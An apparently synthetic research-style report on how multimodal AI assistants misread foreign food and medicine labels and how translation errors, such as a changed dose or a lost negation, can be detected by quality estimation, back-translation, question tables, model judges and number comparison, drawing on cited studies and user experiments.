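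Joining the lines is hard because labels often have columns and print on a curved packet isn't level. When Arief grouped words by their vertical position in the photo, the results were far worse than with no grouping. Most errors of this kind produce nonsense that a reader would notice. But if the words "may contain" get separated from the list that follows them, the translation can list hazelnuts as an ingredient rather than a possible contaminant, and it will still read normally.

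The software misread text in eight of Arief's photographs because several languages appeared side by side. In one case it merged French *gélatine* with Dutch *gelatine*. If the software jumps from the French list to the Dutch one halfway through, the translation can omit everything in between and still look like a single list.

An assistant can also check its reading of a multilingual packet by comparing the ingredient lists. If it finds *Haselnüsse* (hazelnuts) in the German list but no *noisettes* in the French one, it has probably misread one of them. It should also ask whether the packet has a list in a language the traveller can read, which would be better than any translation.

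### Text recognition scores on 36 food packages

Arief runs HalalLens, an app that checks whether food is halal, and drew the test photographs from its users' uploads. The full dataset has 1,043 images, but 993 are synthetic. The published results come from 36 real photographs in 10 languages.

Arief scored four text-recognition engines by F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision (*P*) is the share of the ingredient names returned by the engine that are on the label. Recall (*R*) is the share of the label's ingredients that the engine returned. F1 is 2*PR* ÷ (*P* + *R*), so 1 is perfect and 0 means nothing matched.

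An ingredient name counted as correct only if it matched exactly, ignoring capitalization. If a label lists "sugar, salt, milk powder, cocoa butter" and the engine misses the second comma, it returns three names, "sugar", "salt milk powder" and "cocoa butter", two of them correct. Precision is then 2/3, recall is 2/4 and F1 is 0.57, even though every letter is right and someone with a milk allergy would still see the milk.

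The best engine, docTR, found about 26% of the ingredients and had an overall F1 of 0.193. Google's ML Kit, which runs on the phone, scored 0.180, and the difference was not statistically significant. Allowing up to two wrong characters per name raised docTR's score only to 0.234, so strict marking of spelling doesn't explain the low result.

| Language | Photographs | Best F1 of any engine |
|---|---|---|
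| German | 2 | 0.655 |
| Norwegian | 4 | 0.412 |
| Danish | 1 | 0.263 |
| English | 13 | 0.218 |
| Swedish | 2 | 0.136 |
| French | 6 | 0.119 |
| Turkish | 4 | 0.035 |
| Japanese | 2 | 0.000 |

The German and Japanese scores come from two photographs each, so they are weak evidence about those languages in general. The causes of failure are more informative. Small print was the most common cause, affecting 11 photographs, and the engines recognised less than 10% of text printed below 7 points. Curved surfaces affected seven photographs. Photographs with both problems had an average F1 of 0.02.

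These engines only recognise text. Arief didn't test multimodal models, the kind behind current AI assistants, which take in the image directly and can use context to work out what a word is.

### Misreadings that look normal

Some newer models read difficult scripts much better. Uramová, Petrov and colleagues (2026), in *ImgMT*, had GPT-5.6 Luna translate the text in 462 diagrams, maps and infographics into English. It made no character errors in the three Japanese images, but its character error rate on southern Indian scripts was about 61%. The images were clean computer graphics with short labels, which should be easier to read than a biscuit packet.

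The models differed more in reading text than in translating it. On images with English text, the character error rate was 17% for Kimi K3, 22% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 82% for Claude Haiku 4.5. When Uramová and colleagues supplied the correct text instead of the images, Haiku translated it almost as well as the others.

Multimodal models also fail more dangerously than older engines. An engine that can't make out a word tends to return junk, but a multimodal model may return a likely word. *Reading or Guessing?* (Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues, 2026) compared five open models with two traditional systems on printed Ancient Greek and Arabic texts in which characters had been altered. All five models strayed further from the text on the page than either traditional system did.

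Unfamiliar words are especially risky. According to *When Semantics Mislead Vision* (2025), multimodal models accurately read meaningful words in photographs but often misread made-up ones. A model may also misread a real word that was rare in its training data, such as an uncommon additive or a regional name for a nut, and replace it with a more common word.

A few failures are obvious. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026) describes models that transcribed Korean or Chinese documents in the wrong writing system. A traveller would notice that, but would not notice if a model added a plausible ingredient that isn't on the packet.

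One remedy is to train the model to leave gaps where it can't read the text. In *Seeing is Believing?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on damaged images of identity cards, receipts and prescriptions. They rewarded it for copying clear characters, including blurred but still recognisable ones, and leaving blanks for unreadable ones. On their test of accuracy without invented text, it scored about 28 percentage points higher than GPT-4o.

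An assistant can do something similar without special training. The transcription prompt in *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) instructs the model to write "[illegible]" for any unclear word, and to transcribe without interpreting or translating. An assistant that transcribes the label before translating it can keep the gap in the translation, so the traveller reads "sugar, [unreadable word], salt" and knows which word to ask about. The prompt does not guarantee that every unclear word will be marked, because a model may fail to detect that it is guessing.

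### Blur, framing and rounded packages

*It's trained by non-disabled people* (Garg, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well four models could name the product, brand and variety in 1,859 pictures of household products taken by blind and low-vision people. GPT-4.1 was right for 98.5% of the clear pictures but only 74.9% of those with a fault such as blur, bad framing or rotation. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 95.7% to 71.7%, and two open models fell much further. People could still describe the faulty pictures, since the researchers had excluded any that most reviewers couldn't recognise.

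Blur lowered accuracy more than the other common photo faults. GPT-4.1 identified 89% of products correctly when the only fault was rotation, 84% when it was framing, and 78% when it was blur. When a photo had more than one fault, accuracy was 69.4%.

The wrong answers were often specific. Gemini described a blurred can of kidney beans as sliced strawberries in syrup. When a photo cut off part of the brand name on a pack of Sprite Zero, GPT-4.1 called it Dr Pepper and the other three models called it Pepsi. Garg and colleagues also surveyed 86 blind and low-vision people. One of them, whose husband is very allergic to peaches, said an AI tool had identified canned pears as peaches.

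Rounded labels alone made almost no difference. In clear pictures, GPT-4.1 named 98.8% of products with rounded labels, about the same as for flat ones. This doesn't contradict Arief's result, because a large brand name can stay readable on a curve that makes small print unreadable. Garg and colleagues didn't score ingredient lists, which are harder to read than brand names, so their figures probably overstate how well the same models would check for allergens. Newer models may do better.

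A second photograph can help even if it is only slightly better. All four models failed to identify a box of Mucinex, a cough medicine, when half of the first letter was out of frame. Three of the four identified it in another picture that showed the whole letter, although the box was still blurred and sideways.

### Systems that abstain when evidence is missing

South Africa has drafted rules that would put warnings on foods that are high in sugar, saturated fat or sodium, or that contain artificial sweeteners. Nagayi and colleagues built a system that reads the nutrition table and ingredient list from photographs and applies those rules. If the evidence is missing, unclear or contradictory, the system gives no verdict.

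The researchers checked it on 60 products that people could decide from the same photographs. With text recognition alone, the system abstained on 48.3% of them and got 30 of its 31 decisions right. The researchers then had a multimodal model, Qwen3-VL 8B, reread only the unresolved parts. Abstentions fell to 35.0%, and 38 of 39 decisions were right. The one mistake was an unnecessary warning. The final system abstained on 60% of all 442 products, which better indicates how often it would give no answer in practice.

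The decisions were 97% accurate despite many misreadings. Nine of the 75 ingredient findings that Qwen3-VL returned were wrong, as were 14 of its 61 nutrition readings. It read the sugar in a packet of split peas as 0.7 g per 100 g instead of 2.7 g, but this didn't change the decision because the warning threshold is 10 g. Allergen labels have no such margin, because the word "peanuts" may appear only once, and if the model misses it, the answer is wrong.

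The same group's system for checking legal sodium limits was even more cautious. Nagayi, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *A Conservative OCR-Enabled Workflow for R214 Sodium Screening*, checked 60 products by hand, deliberately including uncertain and disputed cases. The system sent 47 to human review and got 12 of its other 13 decisions right. An older multimodal model working alone, Qwen2.5-VL 7B, sent only 24 to review, but it contradicted the human pass-or-fail verdict on three products, compared with one for the cautious system. It also classified 16 products as outside the scope of the law, while the reviewers found only five.

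When the warning-label system finds none of the ingredients it searches for, it records "not detected" and doesn't treat this as proof that they are absent. An assistant could do the same by telling the traveller "I found no peanuts in the part of the label I can read", which is a much weaker statement than "This contains no peanuts".

### What a typed label leaves out

Some users type the label instead of photographing it. This avoids blur and glare, but the user has to decide what to include, which is hard for someone who can't read the language. They may type the ingredients and leave out a line in smaller print that contains the allergen warning. Typing the label also usually loses any bold type.

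Typing also introduces errors that look like real words or units. A traveller who leaves out French accents turns both *pâte* (dough or paste) and *pâté* into "pate". Someone copying a medicine label who can't find the "µ" in "µg" (micrograms) may type "mg" (milligrams), which makes the dose a thousand times larger.

A paraphrase loses more information. If she writes "it says something about nuts", the assistant can't tell whether nuts were listed as an ingredient, in a "may contain" warning or in a statement that the product has none.

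A photograph's biggest advantage is that it can show when text is missing. An assistant can see a line running off the edge of a picture, but typed text that stops early may look complete. When a user types out a label and an allergy or a dose is at stake, the assistant should ask for a photograph, or at least ask whether the user copied every word. If the user can't send a photograph, the assistant can mark the gap. *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026) includes a prompt that does this for vague questions by instructing a model to insert a "[SPECIFY: missing detail]" placeholder instead of guessing.

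### When a picture settles an ambiguous word

A picture can also help when a word is legible but ambiguous. *When Are Images Needed in Multimodal Machine Translation?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compared translations of English captions into Chinese with and without the matching image. In "The dummies need to be cleaned", "dummies" could mean mannequins or babies' soothers, and the picture showed which was meant. For captions like this, the image raised the average quality score from 82.8 to 86.9 out of 100. It added at most 0.3 points when the words were clear or the rest of the sentence explained them.

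Wang and colleagues also trained a small model to decide from the text alone whether a caption needed its image. It recognised 85% of the captions that did. An assistant could make the same judgement about a typed label before asking for a photo. Uramová and colleagues found that adding the image to text that was already correct didn't improve the translation for any of the four models they tested, so an assistant should have a specific reason to ask for one.

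*Vision-Grounded Machine Interpreting* (2025) found in speech translation experiments that images helped with words that have two meanings but not with ambiguous grammar, and that misleading images cancelled the benefit. A photo of the Berlin implant box would therefore probably not have shown which word "non-" belonged to.

Pictures on food packaging can mislead. If a French cake lists *noix* and has walnuts on the front, walnuts are the more likely meaning, but the picture is advertising and doesn't rule out other nuts. An assistant can use a picture to add a possible allergen, but shouldn't use it to dismiss one. It should also tell the user when a translation depends on the picture. A translation prompt in *VIDA* (2026) gets this information by asking the model which ambiguity the image resolved.

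### When to ask for another photograph, and what to ask for

Another photo is worth asking for if the user still has the packet and the unread text could change what she does. If she is allergic to peanuts and the readable half of the ingredient list includes them, the assistant should tell her at once, without waiting for the other half. A better photo also won't help if the manufacturer didn't have to declare the allergen.

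An assistant should always ask for another photo if a medicine's strength or dose is unclear. It should also ask if the photo shows only the brand name on the box, since the same name can belong to a different drug abroad.

A request for another photo should say what was wrong with the first one and which part of the label the assistant needs. Garg and colleagues found that only 6 of 86 respondents felt very confident that they knew what was wrong with a rejected photo. One person told them, "It's not enough to just say the photo's not of good quality." Sighted users will find it easier to see what went wrong, but they still don't know which part of a foreign label the assistant needs.

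| Problem | What to ask for |
|---|---|
| Only the front of a food packet is visible | The whole ingredient list and any allergen or "may contain" line, even if it is on another side |
| Only the brand name of a medicine is visible | The active ingredient and strength, and the pharmacy label if there is one |
| The text runs off the edge | The same panel with a little blank space on all four sides |
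| The text is blurred or tiny | The packet laid flat, with the panel filling the picture and the camera focused on the text |
| Light reflects off the packet | The same panel tilted away from the light, without flash |
| The text goes round a can or bottle | Several overlapping photos, with the can turned a little each time |

Some people in the survey complained that an app guided them to fit the whole product into the picture when they wanted only a small part of it. For an ingredient list, a close photo of the panel is much better than a photo of the whole packet.

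The assistant can often tell from the text that part of it is missing. The list may start in the middle of a word, open a bracket that never closes, or end at the edge of the picture without a full stop. The assistant can also quote the last few words it read, in the original language, and ask the user to find them on the packet. Even if she doesn't understand them, she can usually match their shapes and see whether any print follows.

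None of this reveals text on another side. The South African researchers had up to 27 photographs of a single product, and for 5 of the 65 products they reviewed by hand, people who looked at every picture still couldn't find enough evidence for a verdict. The assistant should also ask whether there is small print elsewhere, including on an importer's sticker.

A good request for the Belgian biscuits might be: "I can read the French ingredients as far as *sucre* (sugar), but the rest is cut off. Please lay the packet flat and photograph the whole list close up, including any line below it that starts with *Peut contenir* (may contain)."

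### When to stop asking

By default, multimodal models rarely ask for a better view. De Min, Roy and colleagues (2026) gave 22 models pictures in which something hid or blurred the object in *ProactiveBench*, and let them request a change such as moving the obstacle or improving the image. The models identified 79.8% of objects when they saw a clear picture from the start, but their accuracy was more than 60 percentage points lower when they had to ask for one. They mostly guessed or gave up. The models included GPT-5.2 but none from the second half of 2026.

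Telling the models they could ask raised accuracy by only about 8 points, to 25.8%. In 16% of cases, they instead kept asking until they reached the limit and never identified the object.

Training worked better, as long as the model was rewarded less for asking than for answering correctly. De Min and colleagues gave a small model a full point for a correct answer and half or three quarters of a point for a useful request, and its accuracy rose from 11% to about 38%. When a request earned as much as a correct answer, the model made about 15 requests per picture and rarely answered.

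An assistant needs a limit on how many times it asks for another photo of the same text, and two requests seems reasonable. No study has tested that number on labels, but 63% of the people Garg and colleagues surveyed usually needed two or three photos to get the information they wanted, and only about one in ten needed more. The second request should give different instructions, such as to try another angle, because repeating the first will probably produce the same photo.

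If part of the text is still unreadable, the assistant should translate the rest and say exactly which part it couldn't read. It might tell the traveller, "I can't read the last line, which may be an allergy warning. Don't eat these until someone who reads French has checked it."

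## Checks for a bad translation, and what users do with the results

An assistant that can read every word of a text may still translate it wrongly, and its user usually can't tell. Automatic checks for these errors use different evidence and miss different mistakes, which is easiest to see by running each check on the same mistranslation.

Suppose a doctor types "Take 1 tablet every 12 hours with food" and asks for it in Spanish. A correct translation is *Tome 1 tableta cada 12 horas con comida*, but the system drops a digit and returns *Tome 1 tableta cada 2 horas con comida*. The Spanish is fluent, and a patient who follows it day and night will take 12 tablets a day instead of two.

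### Quality estimation

A quality estimation model takes in the English and the Spanish and returns a score, with no human translation to compare against. Developers train it on translations that people have already rated, so the score predicts how a rater would mark the whole sentence. This makes a missing digit hard to catch, because the sentence may still score well if the grammar and every other word are right.

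Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, turned these scores into labels that a doctor could use. Their model, a 2021 version of COMET that needs no professional translation, gave scores from −1 to 1. They labelled a translation "consistent with the source" if it scored above 0.101, as keeping most of the meaning if it scored between 0.072 and 0.101, and as keeping only some of the meaning if it scored below 0.072. The middle band is only 0.029 wide, so a small change in the score could move a sentence from the best label to the worst.

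The researchers tried the labels on 28 sentences from emergency department instructions, which Google Translate had translated into Chinese. Three bilingual physicians judged that nine of the translations posed a moderate, high or life-threatening risk. Of those nine, the model labelled two as consistent and five as keeping most of the meaning, and gave only two the lowest label.

Other tests show the same weakness. *INVAR-Agri* (Oksanen, 2026) describes a 2021 competition to detect critical translation errors, such as a wrong number or a removed negation. For English to German, the best system's answers had a correlation of only 0.55 with the correct ones, where 1 is perfect.

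### Why similarity scores miss a changed dose or a lost "not"

Some checks instead measure similarity by using an embedding model, such as LaBSE, to turn each text into a list of numbers. They then calculate the cosine of the angle between the two lists, *a* and *b*: (*a* · *b*) ÷ (|*a*| |*b*|). Texts on the same topic get similar lists, so these checks can miss a translation that changes "take a tablet every 12 hours" to "take a tablet every 2 hours".

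Word overlap shows the problem more simply. The English sentence has eight different words, counting numbers. Translating the faulty Spanish back into English keeps seven of them, and the two versions contain nine different words between them, so the overlap is 7 ÷ 9, or 0.78. A faithful rewording, "Swallow one pill each morning and another each night during a meal," shares no words with the original, so its overlap is 0. A measure that depends mostly on wording will therefore score the overdose instruction higher than the faithful one.

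Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, found this pattern in a working product that used embedding similarity to check whether a rewritten instruction kept its meaning. The product was set to raise an alarm if the score fell below 0.60, but it raised none when Frias gave it 56 rewrites that changed the meaning. "Withhold the study drug" scored 0.96 against "Administer the study drug". The check did worst on rewrites that weakened "must" to "should" or changed a quantity.

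The test sets were small and Frias built them alone, but other researchers report similar scores. In *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025), the similarity between "No evidence of tumour" and "Evidence of tumour" was between 0.80 and 0.96 on three embedding models. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), a long sentence had a similarity of 0.98 with its negation and 0.96 with a version that added "very well". So the scores of about 0.95 that Anyaegbuna and colleagues reported for four models from 2025 can't rule out dangerous errors.

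The two strongest embedding models that Frias tested could often distinguish a reversal from a paraphrase when both shared the same number of words with the original. But no single cut-off worked well. At the cut-offs that products use, no model averaged more than 70% correct across changed and unchanged meanings, where guessing would give 50%.

### Back-translation

In back-translation, the system translates the Spanish back into English so the doctor can read it. The doctor then compares the result, "Take 1 tablet every 2 hours with food", with the original. If the back-translation is faithful to the Spanish, the error is obvious.

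Oksanen tested how often errors stay visible in a back-translation by planting 5,332 of them in translated manuals for farm machinery, in 24 languages. Each error was a single change, such as a wrong number or a missing "not". A small general-purpose language model then translated the faulty sentences back into English. The error still appeared in the English in 97% of cases for changed numbers, almost 100% for changed units, 94% where "must" was weakened to "should", 85% for removed negations, and 70% where a word was replaced by its opposite.

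The rest disappeared or came back as nonsense. A translation system produces likely English. When the foreign sentence contains an odd instruction, the most likely English may be the instruction the writer intended. The doctor then reads a perfect English sentence and approves the faulty translation behind it.

Training can make this much worse. Oksanen trained the same model on other manuals from the same manufacturer and repeated the test. Weakened obligations now survived in only 30% of cases. In one English manual, the instruction was that used oil "must be collected", which the faulty Estonian weakened to "should". The trained model put "must" back because the manuals normally use it. The model's standard quality scores also rose, so a company looking only at those would have thought the check had improved.

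A hospital could easily make the same mistake. It might reasonably train a system on its own leaflets to improve translations, as the Seattle team did for Vietnamese. But a system trained that way to translate into English would be a poor choice for back-translation, because it would have learned what the hospital's instructions usually say.

If a doctor asks for a back-translation in the same conversation, the original English is still in the model's context, and the model may repeat it instead of translating the Spanish. The back-translation should therefore run in a separate session that contains only the Spanish.

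Back-translation also raises false alarms. A good translation can come back as clumsy or wrong English because the second translation introduced an error, and the doctor can't tell which of the two steps failed.

### Comparing answers to questions

A long back-translation is tedious to compare line by line, and a tired reader may skip over a changed digit. Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *AskQE*, break the comparison into questions. A language model lists the facts in the English source and writes questions about them. It answers each question twice, once from the source and once from the back-translation. For the tablet, the result might look like this:

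| Question | Answer from the original | Answer from the back-translation |
|---|---|---|
| How many tablets should the patient take each time? | 1 tablet | 1 tablet |
| How often should the patient take it? | Every 12 hours | Every 2 hours |
| What should the patient take it with? | Food | Food |

The second row makes the error easy to see, but AskQE can also reduce the table to a single score, which hides it again. One version of the score uses F1 to measure how many words each pair of answers shares. "Every 12 hours" and "Every 2 hours" share two of their three words, so that row scores 0.67. The other rows score 1, and the average is 0.89.

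When researchers planted errors in translations of COVID-19 information, those with harmless spelling mistakes scored 0.82 on average and those with altered meanings scored 0.50. With real translation errors, the scores were much closer, at 0.74 for sentences with no significant error and 0.69 for those with a critical one.

AskQE's score agreed with professional raters on whether to accept a translation in 76% of cases, compared with 64% for xCOMET, a newer quality estimation model. The 76% is less impressive than it sounds, because a rule that could hardly ever reject a translation did almost as well. Ki and colleagues also tried rejecting any translation with more than a set number of mismatched answers. With the limit at five, this rule was right 74% of the time, although AskQE asked an average of only 3.4 questions per translation.

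Lowering the limit to one mismatch cut agreement to 42%, because answers often differ in harmless ways. But a single mismatch can cause an overdose, so an assistant should show the doctor the mismatched rows and let the doctor decide which ones matter.

AskQE also has trouble with changes of intensity, such as "small" becoming "very small". In discharge instructions, the difference between "pain" and "severe pain" may determine whether someone returns to hospital. The method can't catch an error in a detail that no question covers, or one that the back-translation has repaired. Ki and colleagues expected such repairs to be unlikely with a good translation system. Oksanen's results with the untrained model support this expectation for numbers, but not for words replaced by their opposites.

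### A language model as judge

Another check is to ask a language model to compare the English with the Spanish and find the errors. A prompt in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) has the model mark each faulty part of a translation, classify it as minor or major, and score the whole from 0 to 100. A good model would mark *2 horas* as a major error.

A doctor would still need to know what kind of major error it was. The prompt classes both significant changes of meaning and text that is very hard to understand as major errors, so a sixfold overdose and a harmless garbled phrase would get the same rating. For safety-critical translation, the prompt should include a question about what could happen to a patient who followed the translation.

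Model judges have missed some of the errors that matter most. *Semantic Similarity in Radiology Reports via LLMs and NER* (2025) tested how several models rated the similarity of paired reports that differed by a single negation, such as "broken arm" and "no broken arm". Even Llama 3.1, which performed best, tended to rate them as too similar. One of Oksanen's model judges treated most changes from "must" to "should" as no change.

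In Oksanen's study, the small model was at first no better than chance at detecting faulty translations, flagging 19% of them and 19% of the unaltered ones. After training on about 17,000 examples, it flagged 91% of the faulty translations and 3% of the unaltered ones.

However, the judge had mostly learned to detect the kinds of error in its training examples, which included numbers that were doubled, halved or multiplied by 1.5. In the test, it caught at least 86% of numbers that were ten times too large, but between 4% and 55% of those that were ten times too small, depending on the training run. It never detected the error when "Nm", a unit of torque, became "N". A medicine label could contain either kind of error, for example 0.5 mg instead of 5 mg.

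This model was far smaller than those behind current assistants, which would probably do better. But a stronger model can still miss errors when it checks its own work. If it mistranslated "hold the kidney medicine" as "keep taking it", it may well misread the sentence the same way when it checks the translation. A different model is less likely to repeat the mistake.

### A simple comparison of numbers

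A short program can find the missing digit without AI by listing the numbers in each text, 1 and 12 in the English and 1 and 2 in the Spanish, and reporting that they differ. Oksanen's version of this check caught every planted change to a number or unit. It also flagged 38% of harmless edits, including a different way of writing thousands, so the program needs rules for each language's number format.

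The program would miss a change from "twice a day" to "once a day" written in words, and it can't detect a lost "not". Together, the program and the trained judge caught 97% of the planted errors, excluding removed conditions such as "after cleaning", which Oksanen counted separately. An assistant should run a comparison like this on every dosing instruction, since it takes very little computation and can catch an error that the language model might miss.

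### Automatic scores and clinicians' review in Colorado

Hospitals and developers also use automatic scores to choose a translation system. These scores usually compare the system's output with a professional translation. BLEU, one of the most common, counts the words and phrases the two share. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Comparing Large Language Models and Traditional Machine Translation Tools* that such a score penalises a missing filler word as much as a missing medicine name.

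Researchers at the University of Colorado compared automatic scores (BLEU, two similar scores and embedding similarity) with clinicians' reviews of discharge instructions that language models had translated into Spanish. In the results, presented in 2026, the automatic scores were often high where the clinicians found problems with accuracy or fluency (Lammert, 2026, *Researchers Examine Safety Risks in AI-Generated Translation of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*).

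The scores often did not reflect wrong medication instructions, missing advice about when to return to hospital, or mistakes in negation or urgency. Yanjun Gao, one of the researchers, gave the example of "take with food" becoming "do not take with food", which could still score acceptably because so many words match. Embedding models could also fail to distinguish "daily" from "twice daily".

Lammert gives no error counts, so the comparison can't show how often a high score hides a dangerous translation. Still, it matters that this happened in Spanish, the language translation systems have usually handled best. The researchers recommend using automatic scores to choose between models and having people review high-risk content.

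### Doctors deciding whether to hand over a translation

A check is useful only if it leads to a better decision. Mehandru and colleagues tested whether two checks did this for 65 doctors who knew no Chinese. The doctors saw each of the 28 English sentences with Google's Chinese translation and decided whether they would give the translation to a patient who read only Chinese. They then judged the same sentences again, this time with the quality estimation labels (30 doctors) or a back-translation (35 doctors).

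The researchers scored each decision using the doctor's confidence in it, rated from 1 to 5. A right decision earned the confidence rating divided by 5, and a wrong one lost the same amount, so errors scored −1 at full confidence but only −0.2 at the lowest. With scores multiplied by 100, quality estimation raised the average from 11.2 to 19.6. Back-translation left it almost unchanged, at 8.6 compared with 7.9.

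For the riskiest translations, the result was the other way round:

| What the sentence said | Risk from the translation | Right decision with back-translation | Right decision with quality estimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often to take two antibiotics | High | 94% | 53% |
| Surgeons had drained the patient's knee | High | 91% | 37% |
| Resume two epilepsy drugs and take a third for a week | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
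| Drink fluids to stay hydrated | Moderate | 89% | 40% |

Almost half of the doctors who saw a quality label would have handed over the faulty antibiotic instructions. Those who saw a back-translation could see the error in it.

They were also worse at recognising good translations, probably because some of these were back-translated into poor English. Part of their success with dangerous sentences may therefore come from being more suspicious of every translation. That is reasonable for dosing instructions, because approving a bad translation can injure the patient, while rejecting a good one means a delay while someone checks it. The combined score treats the two mistakes as equally serious, which makes back-translation look worse than it is for this purpose.

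The doctors, however, preferred quality estimation. When asked how confident they would be using each tool in their work, they gave quality estimation 2.6 out of 5 and back-translation 1.6. This suggests that a hospital shouldn't choose a check by asking its staff which one they like.

The experiment used 28 sentences, one language and tools that are now several years old. The doctors also had to assume that an interpreter had already gone through the instructions with the patient, which may have made them more willing to hand over a doubtful translation.

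### Four kinds of feedback for people who can't read Spanish

Ki, Duh and Carpuat, who developed AskQE, then compared it with other kinds of feedback in *Should I Share this Translation?* (2025). They recruited 73 English speakers with little or no Spanish. Each participant saw 20 sentences of COVID-19 information with Spanish translations, and decided whether each translation was safe to share with a Spanish-speaking neighbour or needed a bilingual person to review it. Ten of the translations were unsafe, and nearly all of those contained a planted critical error.

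Participants decided first on their own, then again after seeing one of four kinds of feedback: the Spanish with suspected errors highlighted, a short explanation of the translation's quality written by Llama 3, a back-translation, or an AskQE table of questions and answers. The researchers excluded one person who failed the attention checks, leaving 18 in each group.

| Feedback | Right decisions before | Right decisions after | Changed from right to wrong | Unsafe translations still approved |
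|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error highlights | 59% | 65% | 10.0% | 45% |
| Written explanation | 63% | 69% | 13.3% | 32% |
| Back-translation | 60% | 72% | 7.2% | 38% |
| Question table | 66% | 77% | 7.8% | 31% |

The people who got the question table had the highest final accuracy, but they were also the most accurate before they saw it. The table raised their accuracy by about 11 percentage points, the same gain as back-translation produced. The difference in final accuracy between the two groups was not statistically significant.

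Error highlights barely helped, because they marked words in a language the participants couldn't read. One participant complained that the tool "doesn't tell me what the highlighted translated words mean". When the model found no errors, the screen displayed that result, which could falsely reassure people if the model had missed any.

Ki and colleagues define over-reliance as changing a right decision to a wrong one after seeing feedback. Written explanations were the worst by that measure, but it includes people who first approved a good translation and then rejected it, which is inconvenient but safe. The four types of feedback were nearly the same on the change that matters for safety, from rejecting an unsafe translation to approving it. Such changes made up only 4.7% of decisions with explanations, 4.4% with highlights, 4.4% with back-translation and 3.3% with question tables.

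The last column of the table is more worrying. Without feedback, participants approved 49% of the unsafe translations, about what they would have approved by guessing. Even with the question table, they approved almost a third. Written explanations did about as well as question tables on this measure and slightly better than back-translation, but the groups were so small that the order could easily change in another experiment.

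In every group, people were better at approving good translations than at rejecting unsafe ones, although the gap was small for written explanations. With question tables, they correctly judged 85% of the good translations and 69% of the unsafe ones. Because a single accuracy figure doesn't show this difference, a hospital comparing such tools should ask what percentage of unsafe translations users approved.

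For a doctor writing to a patient, the table of questions is still the most promising format. An assistant could limit it to questions about the drug, dose, frequency, duration, prohibitions and reasons to seek help, and put any mismatched answers first. Neither experiment tested this version.

### Readers who can't read the original

Both experiments tested only outgoing translation. An English-speaking traveller with a Japanese medicine label needs incoming translation. If her phone translates its English version back into Japanese, she gets a second text she can't read. Ki and colleagues say that back-translation is unsuitable for people who know only the language of the translation.

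The best evidence on such readers comes from the museum experiment by Xiao and colleagues, in which 452 visitors read English translations of Spanish messages. A fictional Spanish speaker had lost something in the museum, and each message described a place she had been. Visitors picked the photograph they thought matched. Some translations had errors that pointed to the wrong picture. For example, one Spanish message said that she had stepped on letters and signs in many languages, which were on the floor by a lift. The English translation, "Write letters and signs of many languages", suited a picture of a wall of handwritten notes.

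Visitors who knew a little Spanish noticed only bad grammar, and those who knew none didn't notice even that. Both groups chose the wrong picture more often when the translation was misleading, but their confidence did not fall. Visitors who knew Spanish well chose correctly regardless of the English translation.

Participants learned immediately when they were wrong. After losing points to a misleading translation, more of them compared the English with the Spanish, but this didn't help unless they knew the language well. Telling a traveller to check the translation against the original is therefore poor advice. Xiao and colleagues conclude that people relied on faulty translations mainly because they couldn't judge them, not because they were sure the translations were correct.

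Someone with a peanut allergy would read more carefully than the players in this game, who had nothing at stake, but careful reading can't recover a word the translation has left out.

The assistant has to do most of the checking for incoming translation. It could answer questions such as "Does this contain peanuts?" and "How many tablets a day?" twice, once from the foreign label and once from its English translation, and tell the reader if the answers differ. AskQE used only English text to answer its questions because that was more accurate, so comparing answers across languages would need testing with current models.

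The traveller can still check the numbers herself, because most packaging uses the digits 0 to 9 even when the rest of the text is in an unfamiliar script. If the assistant shows the original dosing line beside the translation, she can see whether the "12" on the box is still a "12" in English, though she can't check the words around it.

### General disclaimers and specific warnings

An "AI can make mistakes" notice under every translation is true, but it gives the reader no reason to doubt one translation more than another. If 10 in 100 translations are wrong and all 100 carry the notice, a translation with the notice has a 10% chance of being wrong, the same as it would have without the notice.

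Oksanen's untrained judge ended up working like this kind of disclaimer. When the prompt included three examples of correct answers, the model flagged almost everything, including 99% of the unaltered translations. It caught nearly every error, but its warnings gave almost no indication of which translations were wrong.

A warning that appears only on suspicious sentences can be much more informative, depending on how common errors are. Suppose a checker flags 90% of wrong sentences and 3% of correct ones, close to what Oksanen's trained judge achieved. If a share *p* of all sentences are wrong, the share of flagged sentences that are wrong is 0.9*p* ÷ (0.9*p* + 0.03(1 − *p*)), which is 77% when one sentence in ten is wrong but only 23% when one in a hundred is.

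The same checker could therefore give mostly reliable warnings in a language that the system translates badly, and mostly false alarms in Spanish. Oksanen found something similar with 20 alerts on real Finnish translations by professionals, only one of which pointed to an actual difference in meaning. Users who see that many false alarms will probably ignore the correct warning too.

None of these experiments compared a general disclaimer with a specific statement of uncertainty. The closest evidence comes from the different kinds of feedback people received. Doctors who saw a label such as "retains most of the meaning" could tell that something might be wrong but not what, and many of them approved dangerous translations. Highlights marked where a problem was without explaining what the words meant. Back-translations and question tables showed users what the error was in a language they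 could read, and improved decisions more than highlights did.

Similarly, doctors in Mehandru's experiment most wanted a plain verdict on whether the translation was correct, an explanation of where the errors were, and error categories that made sense in medicine.

This favours warnings that name the doubtful words, give the possible meanings and suggest a way to settle which is right. For the tablet, an assistant could write: "The Spanish may say every 2 hours instead of every 12. Don't give this line to the patient until you have corrected it." If the assistant can correct the line itself, it should do so and rerun the checks.

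A specific warning can also be wrong. When Oksanen's trained judge flagged a changed unit, it quoted the values correctly in only 39% to 74% of cases, depending on the training run. An assistant should copy the doubtful words directly from the text so the user can at least find them on the page.

The studies also didn't count how often current assistants add a general disclaimer or a specific warning to a translation. One common way of scoring translations could discourage specific warnings if developers train or select models on the scores. Any additional text or alternative translation counts as a major error under the judging prompt in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, so "*noix* (walnuts, or possibly nuts in general)" would score lower than "walnuts".

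## Formats that reduced dosing errors and misunderstanding

Patients can get a dose wrong even when the instruction is correct and needs no translation. In a 1982 study, older patients were asked how they would follow a label that said to take one tablet every 6 hours. Of the 37 who answered, only 22% said they would take four tablets a day. *The impact of textual elements on the comprehensibility of drug label instructions* (Maghroudi, van Hooijdonk and colleagues, 2021) reviewed this and 27 other studies of how people understand medicine labels.

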